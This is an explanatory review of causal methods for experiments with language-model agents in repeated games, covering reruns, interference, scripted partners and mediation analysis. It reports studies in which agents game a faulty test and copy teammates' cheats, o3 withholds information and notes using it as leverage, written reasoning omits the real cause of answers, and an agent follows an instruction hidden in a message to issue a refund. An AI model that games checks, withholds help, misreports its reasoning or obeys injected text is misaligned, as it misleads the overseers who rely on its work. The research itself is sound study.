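When researchers change something in a recorded game, they can hold the rest of the game fixed or let it change in response. An open-loop replay keeps the recorded history fixed and recomputes an agent's choices along it. *Coopshift* used an open-loop replay to test two checkpoints on identical records. A closed-loop rerun regenerates all later moves, so one changed move can lead to others.

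Open-loop and closed-loop reruns can give very different estimates. Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate 95% of the time after their partner cooperates and 10% of the time after it defects. In a long game, they cooperate 67% of the time. A new prompt then lowers the 95% to 90% for both copies. In an open-loop rerun, which keeps the recorded history fixed, the cooperation rate drops by 3 percentage points, to 63%. In a closed-loop rerun, each additional defection makes later ones more likely, and the rate settles at 50%, a drop of 17 points. The closed-loop estimate is larger because it includes the agents' reactions to each other's changed moves, while the open-loop estimate covers only how the prompt changes an agent's response to a given past.

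*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses both designs. "Cheap talk" means non-binding messages that don't directly change the payoffs. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played a prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games, each framed in six ways, such as a friendship or a competition between firms. In half the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Each combination of model, game, framing and messaging condition had 100 pairs of agents, for a total of 19,200 ten-round games.

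The main outcome was switching, the share of moves that differ from the same agent's previous move. It averaged 63.8% without messages and 18.9% with them. Switching measures persistence, not cooperation, because an agent that always defects has the same switching rate, zero, as one that always cooperates. Separately, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 58.6% to 82.1%.

Messages reduced switching much more in some models than in others. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 switched 94% of the time and Granite 3.3 92%, because most of their agents alternated between the two moves. Agents that chose each move independently, with fixed odds, would switch at most half the time. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but only by 15 in Gemma 2 and 8 in Falcon 3. Much of the average drop therefore came from Qwen and Granite agents no longer alternating.

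These main runs were not matched, because the researchers generated each game independently and without a fixed seed. Agents that could send messages also received much longer instructions, which told them to judge messages critically and said that both sides were expected to use messages to raise their own scores. The 45-point fall is the effect of the messages and these instructions together.

Three follow-up experiments try to find out where the effect comes from:

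| Experiment | Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Seven message conditions | Open-loop | The immediate effect of the current message, including its content and apparent author |
| History-by-message test | Open-loop | How the partner's last move changes the immediate effect of a message |
| Activation ablation | Closed-loop | The effect on the whole game of removing one component of the model's internal state |

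### Seven versions of the current message

For the first follow-up, the researchers took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and recomputed each one with seven versions of the current message. They read the probabilities of the two moves directly from the model, so there were no draws to match. If *p*ₜ is the probability of the first move in round *t*, the chance that two successive moves differ is

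*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*p*ₜ₊₁.

The table shows how many percentage points each version lowered this chance compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
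| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated text consisted of statements like "The sky is blue." In Qwen, it had more than half the effect of a real message when the prompt presented it as unrelated, but it increased switching when it appeared to come from the partner. The estimated effect of a message's content is therefore about 6 points when compared with text presented as unrelated, and about 21 points when compared with text that appeared to come from the partner. In Falcon, plain unrelated text had as much effect as a real message.

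Qwen responded just as strongly to its own message when the prompt attributed it to the partner. The two agents may have written similar messages, or Qwen may respond to any relevant message that seems to come from its partner.

The current message made almost no difference to Granite's moves, even though messages cut switching by 74 points in the full games. Feedback between the agents could explain the rest of that effect, but so could other parts of the prompt. The "no message" prompt still contained the long instructions about messages, the messages from earlier rounds and the moves that followed them, and any of these could have kept Granite's moves steady. All the histories came from games with messages. Repeating the test on histories from games without messages would show whether a message can interrupt the alternation once it has begun.

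### The partner's last move

The history-by-message test crosses the partner's last move with its current message. The prompt shows the partner's last move as either A or B (A is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma), and in the message the partner promises to pursue either mutual benefit or its own highest score. The agent's own last move is always A.

In Gemma, the self-interested message raised expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the cooperative message when the partner had just played A, but lowered it by 24.3 points when the partner had played B. Averaged over the partner's two moves, the message's effect is a drop of only about 6 points. The study measures interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which is 18.1 points in Gemma, 20.3 in Falcon, 16.3 in Granite and 3.4 in Qwen.

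How the models respond to a message depends on what the partner has just done. The test does not show whether they then cooperate, because less switching can mean steadier cooperation or steadier defection. The researchers inserted the partner's last move without changing the earlier rounds, so some prompts may describe games that would rarely occur.

### Removing a component during play

The activation ablation is a closed-loop experiment with Qwen and Falcon in the prisoner's dilemma. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for cooperative and self-interested messages, which gave them a direction. Each time an agent chose a move, they removed the part of the activations along this direction, then let the game continue from the resulting moves. For each layer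 they tested, they compared 60 of these games with 60 normal games that had the same seeds.

Removing the component from layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, the largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20. Removing it from layers up to 18 did not significantly increase switching in either model. Qwen's individual choices remained confident after the removal at layer 22, so the removal made it alternate rather than choose at random.

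The ablation shows that persistence in these games depends on something in the later layers, but not that messages produce persistence through this component. The researchers did not remove a random direction for comparison in the closed-loop games, so other ablations of the same layers might disrupt play too. The messages that define the direction also favour different moves, so the component may represent a preferred move rather than a cooperative intention.

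The shared seeds probably gave both runs in a pair the same random draws only until the first changed move or message. After that, the texts could differ in length and use up random numbers at different rates. This does not bias the average over 60 pairs, but no pair shows what would have happened in one particular game.

### Redrawing one step at a time

When cooperation collapses in a recorded game, a researcher may want to know which move caused it. Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, looks for the decisive step in an AI agent's failure. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. It would be a mistake to blame the step of issuing the refund, because it only carries out the earlier decision.

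The program can force a different action, replace the result of an action, edit the history or switch to another model partway through. Its basic operation is simpler and changes only the draw:

1. Keep all steps before step *k* as they were.
2. Let the same model choose step *k* again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of failures with the original outcome.

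Redrawing step *k* also redraws every later step, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose a single defection in round four started a collapse in cooperation. If redrawing round four prevents the collapse in 60% of reruns, redrawing round one may prevent it just as often, because round four is then redrawn too. Shah therefore identifies the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically significant effect, called the "point of commitment".

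The round this rule picks depends on the number of reruns. If redrawing round five prevents the collapse in 4% of cases, that rate would probably not be distinguishable from zero with 50 reruns, so the rule would pick round four. With 500 reruns, the effect would be significant and the rule would pick round five. Setting a minimum effect size in advance would avoid this.

The rule also picks only one step, although a failure may need two. Shah tested this with an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total of the two steps' effects is 1.61, which implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of redraws. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The total is therefore larger than 0.91, the effect of redrawing both steps.

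The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, solves this. It measures how much the chance of failure rises when a step keeps its original bad outcome, and averages this over the orders in which the steps could be fixed:

- If the step comes first, failure rises from 9% to 30%, a contribution of 0.21.
- If it comes second, failure rises from 30% to 100%, a contribution of 0.70.

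The average is about 0.455 for each step, and the two averages add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. So far Shah has validated the program on small artificial processes with known causes, not on games between language models.

### Necessity and sufficiency in a particular run

Blame for one collapse and predictions about the next call for different causal claims. The probability of necessity, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, suits the first, because it concerns runs in which both the cause and the outcome occurred. The second calls for the probability of sufficiency. Among runs with neither the cause nor the outcome, this is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the outcome. With *p*₁ and *p*₀ again the outcome rates with and without the cause, it equals

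1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀).

For Li and Shirado's GPT-4o agents with 15 reasoning steps, necessity was 0.94 and sufficiency was 0.66. About 66% of the agents that cooperated without reasoning would therefore have defected with it.

The two probabilities can be much further apart. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, online discussions turn into harassment 30% of the time without automated replies to uncivil comments and 8% of the time with them. The lack of replies has a necessity of 0.73 and a sufficiency of 0.24. Replies would have prevented most escalations, but most of the discussions that stayed civil with replies would have stayed civil without them.

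Like necessity, sufficiency is only a lower bound if the cause sometimes works in the opposite direction. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking for this by looking at how effects vary across runs, but reruns with shared draws can hide it. When there are two moves, Gumbel-max noise cannot turn a defector into a cooperator if the treatment lowers the probability of cooperation, so the absence of such cases would reflect the sampler and not the agent. The reversed sampler from the earlier example would produce many of them from the same probabilities.

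The formulas also describe a typical run, not a particular one. The necessity of 0.94 applies to a defecting agent when nothing else is known about it. In a repeated game, a researcher can get a figure specific to that game's history by restarting from the round before the defection, many times with the cause and many times without it, and applying the formula to the resulting rates. If the researcher also reuses the original noise and sampler, the answer for a single run becomes yes or no.

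Whether a factor was necessary for an outcome depends on how the researcher defines that outcome. Suppose removing a persona from a recorded ten-round game raises the number of cooperative moves from two out of 20 to eight, or 40%. The persona was necessary for the collapse if "collapse" means less than 25% cooperation, but not if it means less than 50%, because cooperation would have fallen below 50% anyway. Goyal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several thresholds, which also prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the answer they prefer.

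## Separating an agent's own behaviour from its partners' influence

When a researcher changes one agent's prompt and lets the game continue, the agent's partners see different moves and change their own. The agent then responds to those changes, so its cooperation rate depends partly on its partners. This is interference, in which one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. Causal inference usually assumes no interference. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) gives infectious disease as an obvious exception, because one person's risk of infection can depend on how many others are vaccinated.

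### One persona with four different effects

Suppose two copies of a model play a long game. Each cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% of the time after its partner defects. A selfish persona lowers both figures by 20 points, to 70% and 10%. If the partner's cooperation rate is *c*, the agent's own rate is 0.3 + 0.6*c* without the persona and 0.1 + 0.6*c* with it. Solving these equations for both agents together gives their long-run rates:

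| Who has the persona | Agent A cooperates | Agent B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 75% |
| A only | 44% | 56% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

Depending on the comparison, the persona lowers cooperation by

- about 12 points, if the researcher compares A with B in the mixed pair
- 20 points, if A plays a script that cooperates in a random 75% of rounds whatever A does
- 31 points, if A gets the persona and B does not, compared with a pair in which neither has it
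- 50 points, if both agents get the persona.

The comparison within the mixed pair gives the smallest figure because B, the supposedly untreated agent, has also become less cooperative.

Athey and Imbens set out the standard terms for such effects. A direct effect comes from changing one unit's treatment while the others keep theirs, and an indirect effect comes from changing the others' treatment while the unit keeps its own. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) writes the total effect as the sum of the two. Here, B's cooperation falls by 19 points when only A has the persona. This is the indirect effect, and adding the direct effect of 31 points gives the total of 50.

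A direct effect in this sense is measured with the partner's treatment held fixed, but the partner's moves can still change. Of the 31 points, 20 come from the persona changing how A responds to a given move. The other 11 come from B retaliating and A reacting to the retaliation.

### Scripted partners

A researcher can exclude the partner's reaction by replacing the partner with a short program. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses several kinds. A fixed script makes the same move every round, a matching script copies the agent's previous move, and a "forgiving trigger" punishes a selfish move for one round. The scripts may use the agent's past choices but never its current one, so the two players still choose simultaneously.

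With a fixed script, the partner's moves are the same with and without the treatment, so any average difference comes from the agent. A matching script reacts to the agent, which reintroduces some feedback, but the researcher knows the rule exactly and the treatment can't change it.

Scripts can also reveal differences that self-play hides. When copies of one model fill every seat and all contribute equally, each may be responding to the others or following a fixed rule. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this with a collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players lose their savings with a probability set by the researchers.

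In self-play, agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round, and Qwen3-235B agents mostly did the same until the last round. Huynh and colleagues then placed one agent with five scripted players that either always contributed 4 units or never contributed. The agent earns most by contributing nothing in both cases, because the first group fills the pool by itself in six rounds and one agent cannot fill it alone with the second. But an agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably contribute while it learns how they play, so the researchers also counted contributions made after the pool was full or could no longer be filled. Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about one unit or less per game after that point, while Qwen3 contributed 8 to 12 and Grok 4.20 contributed 11 to 16.

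*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tests how changing a persona from a paragraph to a bullet list affects cooperation, comparing agents that play scripted partners with agents that play each other. Each script always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or copied the agent's last move. The table shows the size of the change in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Model | Average over four scripts | Two copies of the model |
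|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

In three models, the change was more than twice as large when two copies played each other. Feedback between agents would produce this pattern. But in mutual play both agents received the new format, and the prompts apparently used a different name for the other player. Giving the new format to only one of the two agents would show how much of the increase comes from the partner also receiving it. The DeepSeek result may not mean that interaction weakened the effect, because averaging the sizes of differences without their signs prevents chance differences from cancelling out.

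### Treating one agent or a share of the group

In a one-sided design, the researcher treats only one agent in each pair. Comparing each agent with agents in untreated pairs gives the direct effect on the treated agent and the indirect effect on its partner. Liu and colleagues' pairs of short-memory and long-memory agents follow this design, although the researchers did not swap the roles.

The researcher has to assign the treatment separately to the agent and to its partners. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment with 81 groups of people, everyone in a group could delegate to an AI agent. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate mixes the effect of a person's own delegation with the effect of other people's.

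For larger groups, Athey and Imbens describe a two-stage design. The researcher first randomly assigns each group a share of agents to treat, then randomly chooses which agents in the group to treat. The researcher usually has to assume that only the number of treated partners matters, not which partners they are. A group of six has 64 possible assignments, but under this assumption an agent can be in only 12 situations (treated or not, with zero to five treated partners).

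Comparing treated with untreated agents in the same small group does not hold the number of treated partners fixed. If three of six agents are treated, each treated agent has two treated partners and each untreated agent has three. Comparing treated agents in groups with three treated members to untreated agents in groups with two gives a better estimate of the direct effect, because all of these agents have two treated partners. Comparing untreated agents across groups with different shares of treated members gives the indirect effect.

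The average effect on a whole group also depends on the share of agents treated. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that this "overall effect" is defined only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. A result from groups where half the agents have a persona therefore does not predict what happens when all of them have it.

Huynh and colleagues varied the proportion of each model by mixing two models in groups of six, with one to five agents from the first model. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, which left no margin when the Qwen3 agent contributed nothing in the last round, as it usually did. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents contributed slightly more than their share, so their groups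 could absorb the same shortfall. One agent's behaviour can therefore decide the group's result even if its partners hardly change their own behaviour.

The researchers also calculated that 92% of the 323 failed mixed games with Qwen3 would have succeeded if Qwen3 had contributed 2 units in the last round whenever it contributed nothing. They stress that this is a calculation, not a tested intervention. It is unusually reliable, though, because all players choose their last moves simultaneously and nobody can react afterwards. Estimating the effect of the same change in round three would require a closed-loop rerun, because players could react to it in later rounds.

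These tables have two weaknesses as causal comparisons. Like Li and Shirado's groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents, they replace whole models, which differ in many properties. Each model also occupied a fixed block of seats within a cell, so the group's composition and seating changed together. Randomising the seats in every game would solve the second problem.

### Randomising whole groups

In group randomisation, either every agent in a group gets the treatment or none does. In the persona example, this design measures the 50-point effect. That is the relevant figure for someone who plans to change all the agents in a system at once, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from feedback.

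The design needs many groups because each group counts as one observation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, examined how much agents in one group depend on each other. They gave eight copies of a Qwen3 model private briefs about a public budget. In some runs the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they had no contact. Before and after each run, the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

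In the first of two scenarios, agents' answers shifted by 1.68 points (summed over five traits) with conversation and by 0.76 points without it. When agents wrote a similar amount on their own, the shift was 1.45 points. About three quarters of the extra shift therefore occurred without a partner, and chance could explain the rest (P = 0.14). The second scenario gave similar results.

The correlation between agents in the same run is better evidence of dependence than a shift in the average, because eight agents could all change their answers independently. This correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. Repeated dilemmas can produce much stronger dependence.

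### When help is free

A group of agents may do badly because its members won't help each other or because they can't do the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these causes in a setting that isn't a social dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by refusing to help. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds. Each starts with ten of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each of which needs four specific pieces. Agents can ask for pieces, send them while keeping their own copy, and submit finished tasks. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise the group's revenue and cooperate.

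A program that requests, sends and submits everything immediately completes about 204 tasks. Groups of o3 agents completed 17% as many, and groups of o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the communication at a time for all ten agents. In one condition, the system sent every useful request, and agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request, and agents decided what to request. Agents submitted their own tasks in both conditions. The table shows output as a percentage of the program's, from five runs per cell.

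| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better when the system requested information for it, so its main problem was making those requests. When the system answered requests automatically, o3 came close to the maximum, which shows that it can request pieces of information and submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they withhold information.

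This conclusion assumes that automating one activity leaves the others unchanged. The o3-mini results contradict that assumption, because the model's output fell by two thirds when the system made its requests automatically. If automation had only removed failures to ask, output could not have fallen. The share of requests that o3-mini answered dropped from 95% to 77%, and the share of ready tasks it submitted dropped from 95% to 61%. An agent that wants to withhold information has no reason to leave its own finished tasks unsubmitted. The large number of automatic requests may have overloaded the agents. Without automation, o3-mini answered a larger share of requests than Claude Sonnet 4, so there is little reason to call it unwilling to share information.

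The evidence that o3 itself was uncooperative is stronger. Without automation, it answered only 60% of requests, and 39% of its private notes contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with 0.1% for o3-mini. When the researchers paid agents a small bonus for each piece they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus may also have reminded agents to send pieces, since spelling out the best procedure alone raised output to 63.

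Even so, o3 could have refused fewer than 83% of requests and still reached only 17% of the best result, because each task needs four pieces. If each of four requests has an independent 60% chance of an answer, all four pieces arrive only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Repeated requests improve those odds, but modest withholding can still cause a large loss.

The decomposition separates two activities, but it doesn't separate an agent's own behaviour from its partners' influence. Some o3 agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything, and a group in which everyone waits makes no progress, even if each member would answer a helpful partner. Placing one o3 agent with nine scripted agents that always help would show whether it withholds information from them too.

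### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on whether agents break a team rule after seeing a teammate break it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got the faulty test to pass.

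In team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Vaid often planted the record, which made the teammate a kind of script. Agents that read a planted record could not influence it or each other, so each was a separate observation. These comparisons all used GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Change to the record or instructions | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Add one accepted cheat | 44% → 96% |
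| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% → 68% |
| Remove the labels "accepted" and "rejected" | 81 → 74 of 84 |
| Remove the sentence explaining acceptance | 81 → 68 of 84 |

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat, labelled either accepted or rejected. Nearly all of them copied the accepted cheat, and most copied the rejected one. Because only the label differed, it must have caused the difference in copying. Since most agents copied even the rejected cheat, the result also suggests that working code influences agents without approval. The accepted cheat affected every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

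The sentence explaining acceptance said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with this sentence and 4 of 68 without it. Vaid attributes the difference to the sentence, but the agents given it worked alone, while those without it belonged to teams. Working alone is probably not the reason, since only 7% of lone agents cheated in an earlier experiment without the sentence. Testing lone agents with and without it in the same experiment would isolate the sentence's effect.

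In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These percentages do not measure the effect of seeing a cheat. Vaid assigned exposure only to the planted cheater's six neighbours, at most 72 agents across all the networks. Other agents' exposure depended on whether their neighbours chose to cheat, and whatever led those neighbours to cheat may have affected them too. In some networks, for example, the honest agents posted warnings, which kept cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Agents in networks without warnings were therefore more likely both to cheat and to have cheating neighbours. Pooling the two kinds of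 network would produce a gap between agents with and without cheating neighbours even if no agent copied another.

The problem an agent worked on could have the same effect. No agent cheated on the second of the two problems, and the published counts imply that four of the 12 networks worked on it. If the 2% figure includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the difference between the problems.

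Twelve networks are also few for comparisons between networks. The counts imply that the comparison of warnings with silence used four networks of each kind. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in those with clustered links, but this comparison apparently used two networks of each kind. Even if both random networks had more cheating than both clustered ones, an exact test would give a P-value of 0.33.

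The planted-record experiments make it likely that copying contributed to the spread. To measure how much, a researcher could choose a random position in each of many networks, plant a cheater there in only some of them, and compare agents at the same distance from that position in networks with and without the cheater. In the first round after the cheat, the difference between the two sets of immediate neighbours would be the effect of seeing it. In later rounds, differences between more distant agents would show how far the cheating had spread.

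## Testing the mechanism behind an effect

Vaid's planted records show that agents cheat more after seeing an accepted cheat, but not why. A randomised experiment gives the same result whether an agent concludes that nobody enforces the rule or just reuses working code it finds. Visible enforcement would help in the first case, and hiding the code in the second.

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment is thought to produce its effect. Researchers look for mediators in agents' written explanations of their reasons, in agents' actions between the treatment and the outcome, and in a model's internal activations.

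### What agents write about their reasons

When agents reason in writing, researchers can count words or have another model label the motives. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a language model to check game reasoning for 17 kinds of justification, such as judging whether the other player can be trusted. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents that increasingly cooperated were 63.4 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than agents that increasingly defected.

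Agents write their stated reasons after the treatment, so these reasons are another outcome. A treatment could change the move and the stated reason separately, and the two would still be correlated. Yadav and colleagues, who analysed 8,807 private notes from 45 runs, concede that a model may write reasons that justify a choice rather than produce it. They argue that the notes are still informative because their patterns are consistent across runs. However, a model that always justified its choices in the same way would produce equally consistent patterns.

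The real cause may also be missing from a model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a test in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar omissions without planted hints. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

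Changing a model's written reasoning gives better evidence of the mechanism than reading it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and one around it. If changing the reasoning changes the answer, the model is using the route through the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) removed sentences from a model's reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and also examined its activations. It concludes that the text is a partial account, because the model sometimes used concepts it had not written down.

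The word counts in *The Memory Curse* are therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. Liu and colleagues also found that cooperation still varied with memory length when their models wrote no reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the only way memory affects cooperation.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a selfish persona lowers cooperation from 80% to 40%. Some of the drop may come from the agent's aims, and some from a belief that its partner will defect. Treat the belief as the mediator. Let *M*(1) be the belief an agent forms with the persona, *M*(0) the belief it forms without it, and *Y*(*t*, *m*) its outcome with treatment *t* and belief *m*. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, divide the total effect into two parts:

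- indirect effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))
- direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

The direct effect is how much cooperation changes when the persona changes but the belief stays the same, and the indirect effect is how much it changes when the belief then changes too, with the new persona kept. If agents with the persona but the original belief would cooperate 60% of the time, each effect is −20 points, and they add up to the 40-point drop.

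We cannot observe *Y*(1, *M*(0)) in an ordinary run, because it combines the persona with the belief the agent would have formed without it. Randomising the persona therefore identifies the total effect but not the direct or indirect effect. If the mediator and the outcome are both binary, this experiment cannot even establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

Researchers can also set the mediator themselves, for example by telling an agent how likely its partner is to cooperate. This works only if the statement affects cooperation solely through the agent's belief about its partner. Even then, the indirect effect can be negative when the treatment raises the mediator on average and the mediator raises the outcome on average. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) gives an example in which a treatment switches a mediator on in 30% of cases and off in 10%, and the mediator prevents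 the outcome in all of these cases. In the other 60%, the mediator would produce the outcome, but the treatment does not change the mediator. On average, the treatment raises the mediator by 20 points (30 − 10) and the mediator raises the outcome by 20 points (60 − 40). The indirect effect is nevertheless −20 points, because the treatment changes the mediator only in cases where the mediator prevents the outcome.

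Written reasoning has an advantage as a mediator because a program can move it between conditions. A researcher could have a model reason without the persona, insert that text after the persona prompt and ask for a move. This pairs the persona with reasoning written without it, which never happens in ordinary runs. But the inserted text may clash with the persona, and the model may respond to the clash.

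### How a hidden common cause can look like a mechanism

Most mediation studies randomise only the treatment and record the mediator as it occurs. Researchers then have to assume that nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome among runs with the same treatment and the same recorded background. This assumption is part of what statisticians call "sequential ignorability".

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two versions of a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought that the report changed tolerance of the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. But a student's political ideology could affect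 both their concern for public order and their tolerance of the Klan. Randomisation did not remove this confounder, because the researchers had randomised which version students watched, not how much they cared about public order.

A game with invented numbers shows how wrong the analysis can be. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, a scripted partner defects in round one. The treatment is a selfish persona, the supposed mediator is whether the agent mentions distrust before round two, and the outcome is whether the agent defects in round two. Mentioning distrust has no effect on whether the agent defects.

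| Partner's first move | Persona | Agents that mention distrust | Agents that defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | No | 0% | 10% |
| Cooperate | Yes | 50% | 30% |
| Defect | No | 50% | 70% |
| Defect | Yes | 100% | 90% |

The persona raises defection by 20 points after either first move. If the researcher ignores the first move and pools the runs, the defection rate is 70% among agents that mention distrust and 30% among the others, with or without the persona. Agents mention distrust in 75% of runs with the persona and 25% without it, so the researcher would wrongly attribute the whole 20-point effect to distrust, which contributes nothing to it.

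Recording the partner's first move would solve the problem here, because the persona cannot affect it. But when two agents play each other, the treatment affects much of what happens before a later decision. Imai and colleagues point out that when the treatment has affected the common causes, adjusting for them is not enough without further assumptions. Mediation analysis is therefore especially hard to justify in repeated games.

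### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used mediation analysis to study why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. The agents had the same goals, so they did not face a social dilemma. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

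The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both targets. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

In one set-up, a single agent wrote the program, and in the other, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. Every agent in a run used the same Claude model, and each combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

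The proposed mediator was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen that it harmed patients, and tried to fix the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much each set-up improved on the basic team, with and without adjusting for these three behaviours. The figures are in percentage points of safety score, pooled over the five models.

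| Set-up compared with the basic team | Gain | Gain after adjustment | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The gains are causal effects because the researchers assigned the set-ups, but Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are not, because the agents' behaviour determined the mediators. One possible common cause is the manager's division of the work, since a poor division could produce a program that is both hard to test and bad at finding sepsis. A single agent has no manager, so the division of work is itself a result of the treatment, and common causes of that kind are the hardest to adjust for.

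The measurements also have problems. The annotating model knew each run's final score. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the score and to provide a quotation for every positive label, but annotating some runs without the score would show whether knowing it affected the labels. Agents can also discover harm only when there is some to find, so this measure combines their vigilance with the quality of their first draft. With testing and fixing held fixed, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points lower.

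The three behaviours explained much less of the single agent's advantage in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. They accounted for 16% of the 12.4-point advantage.

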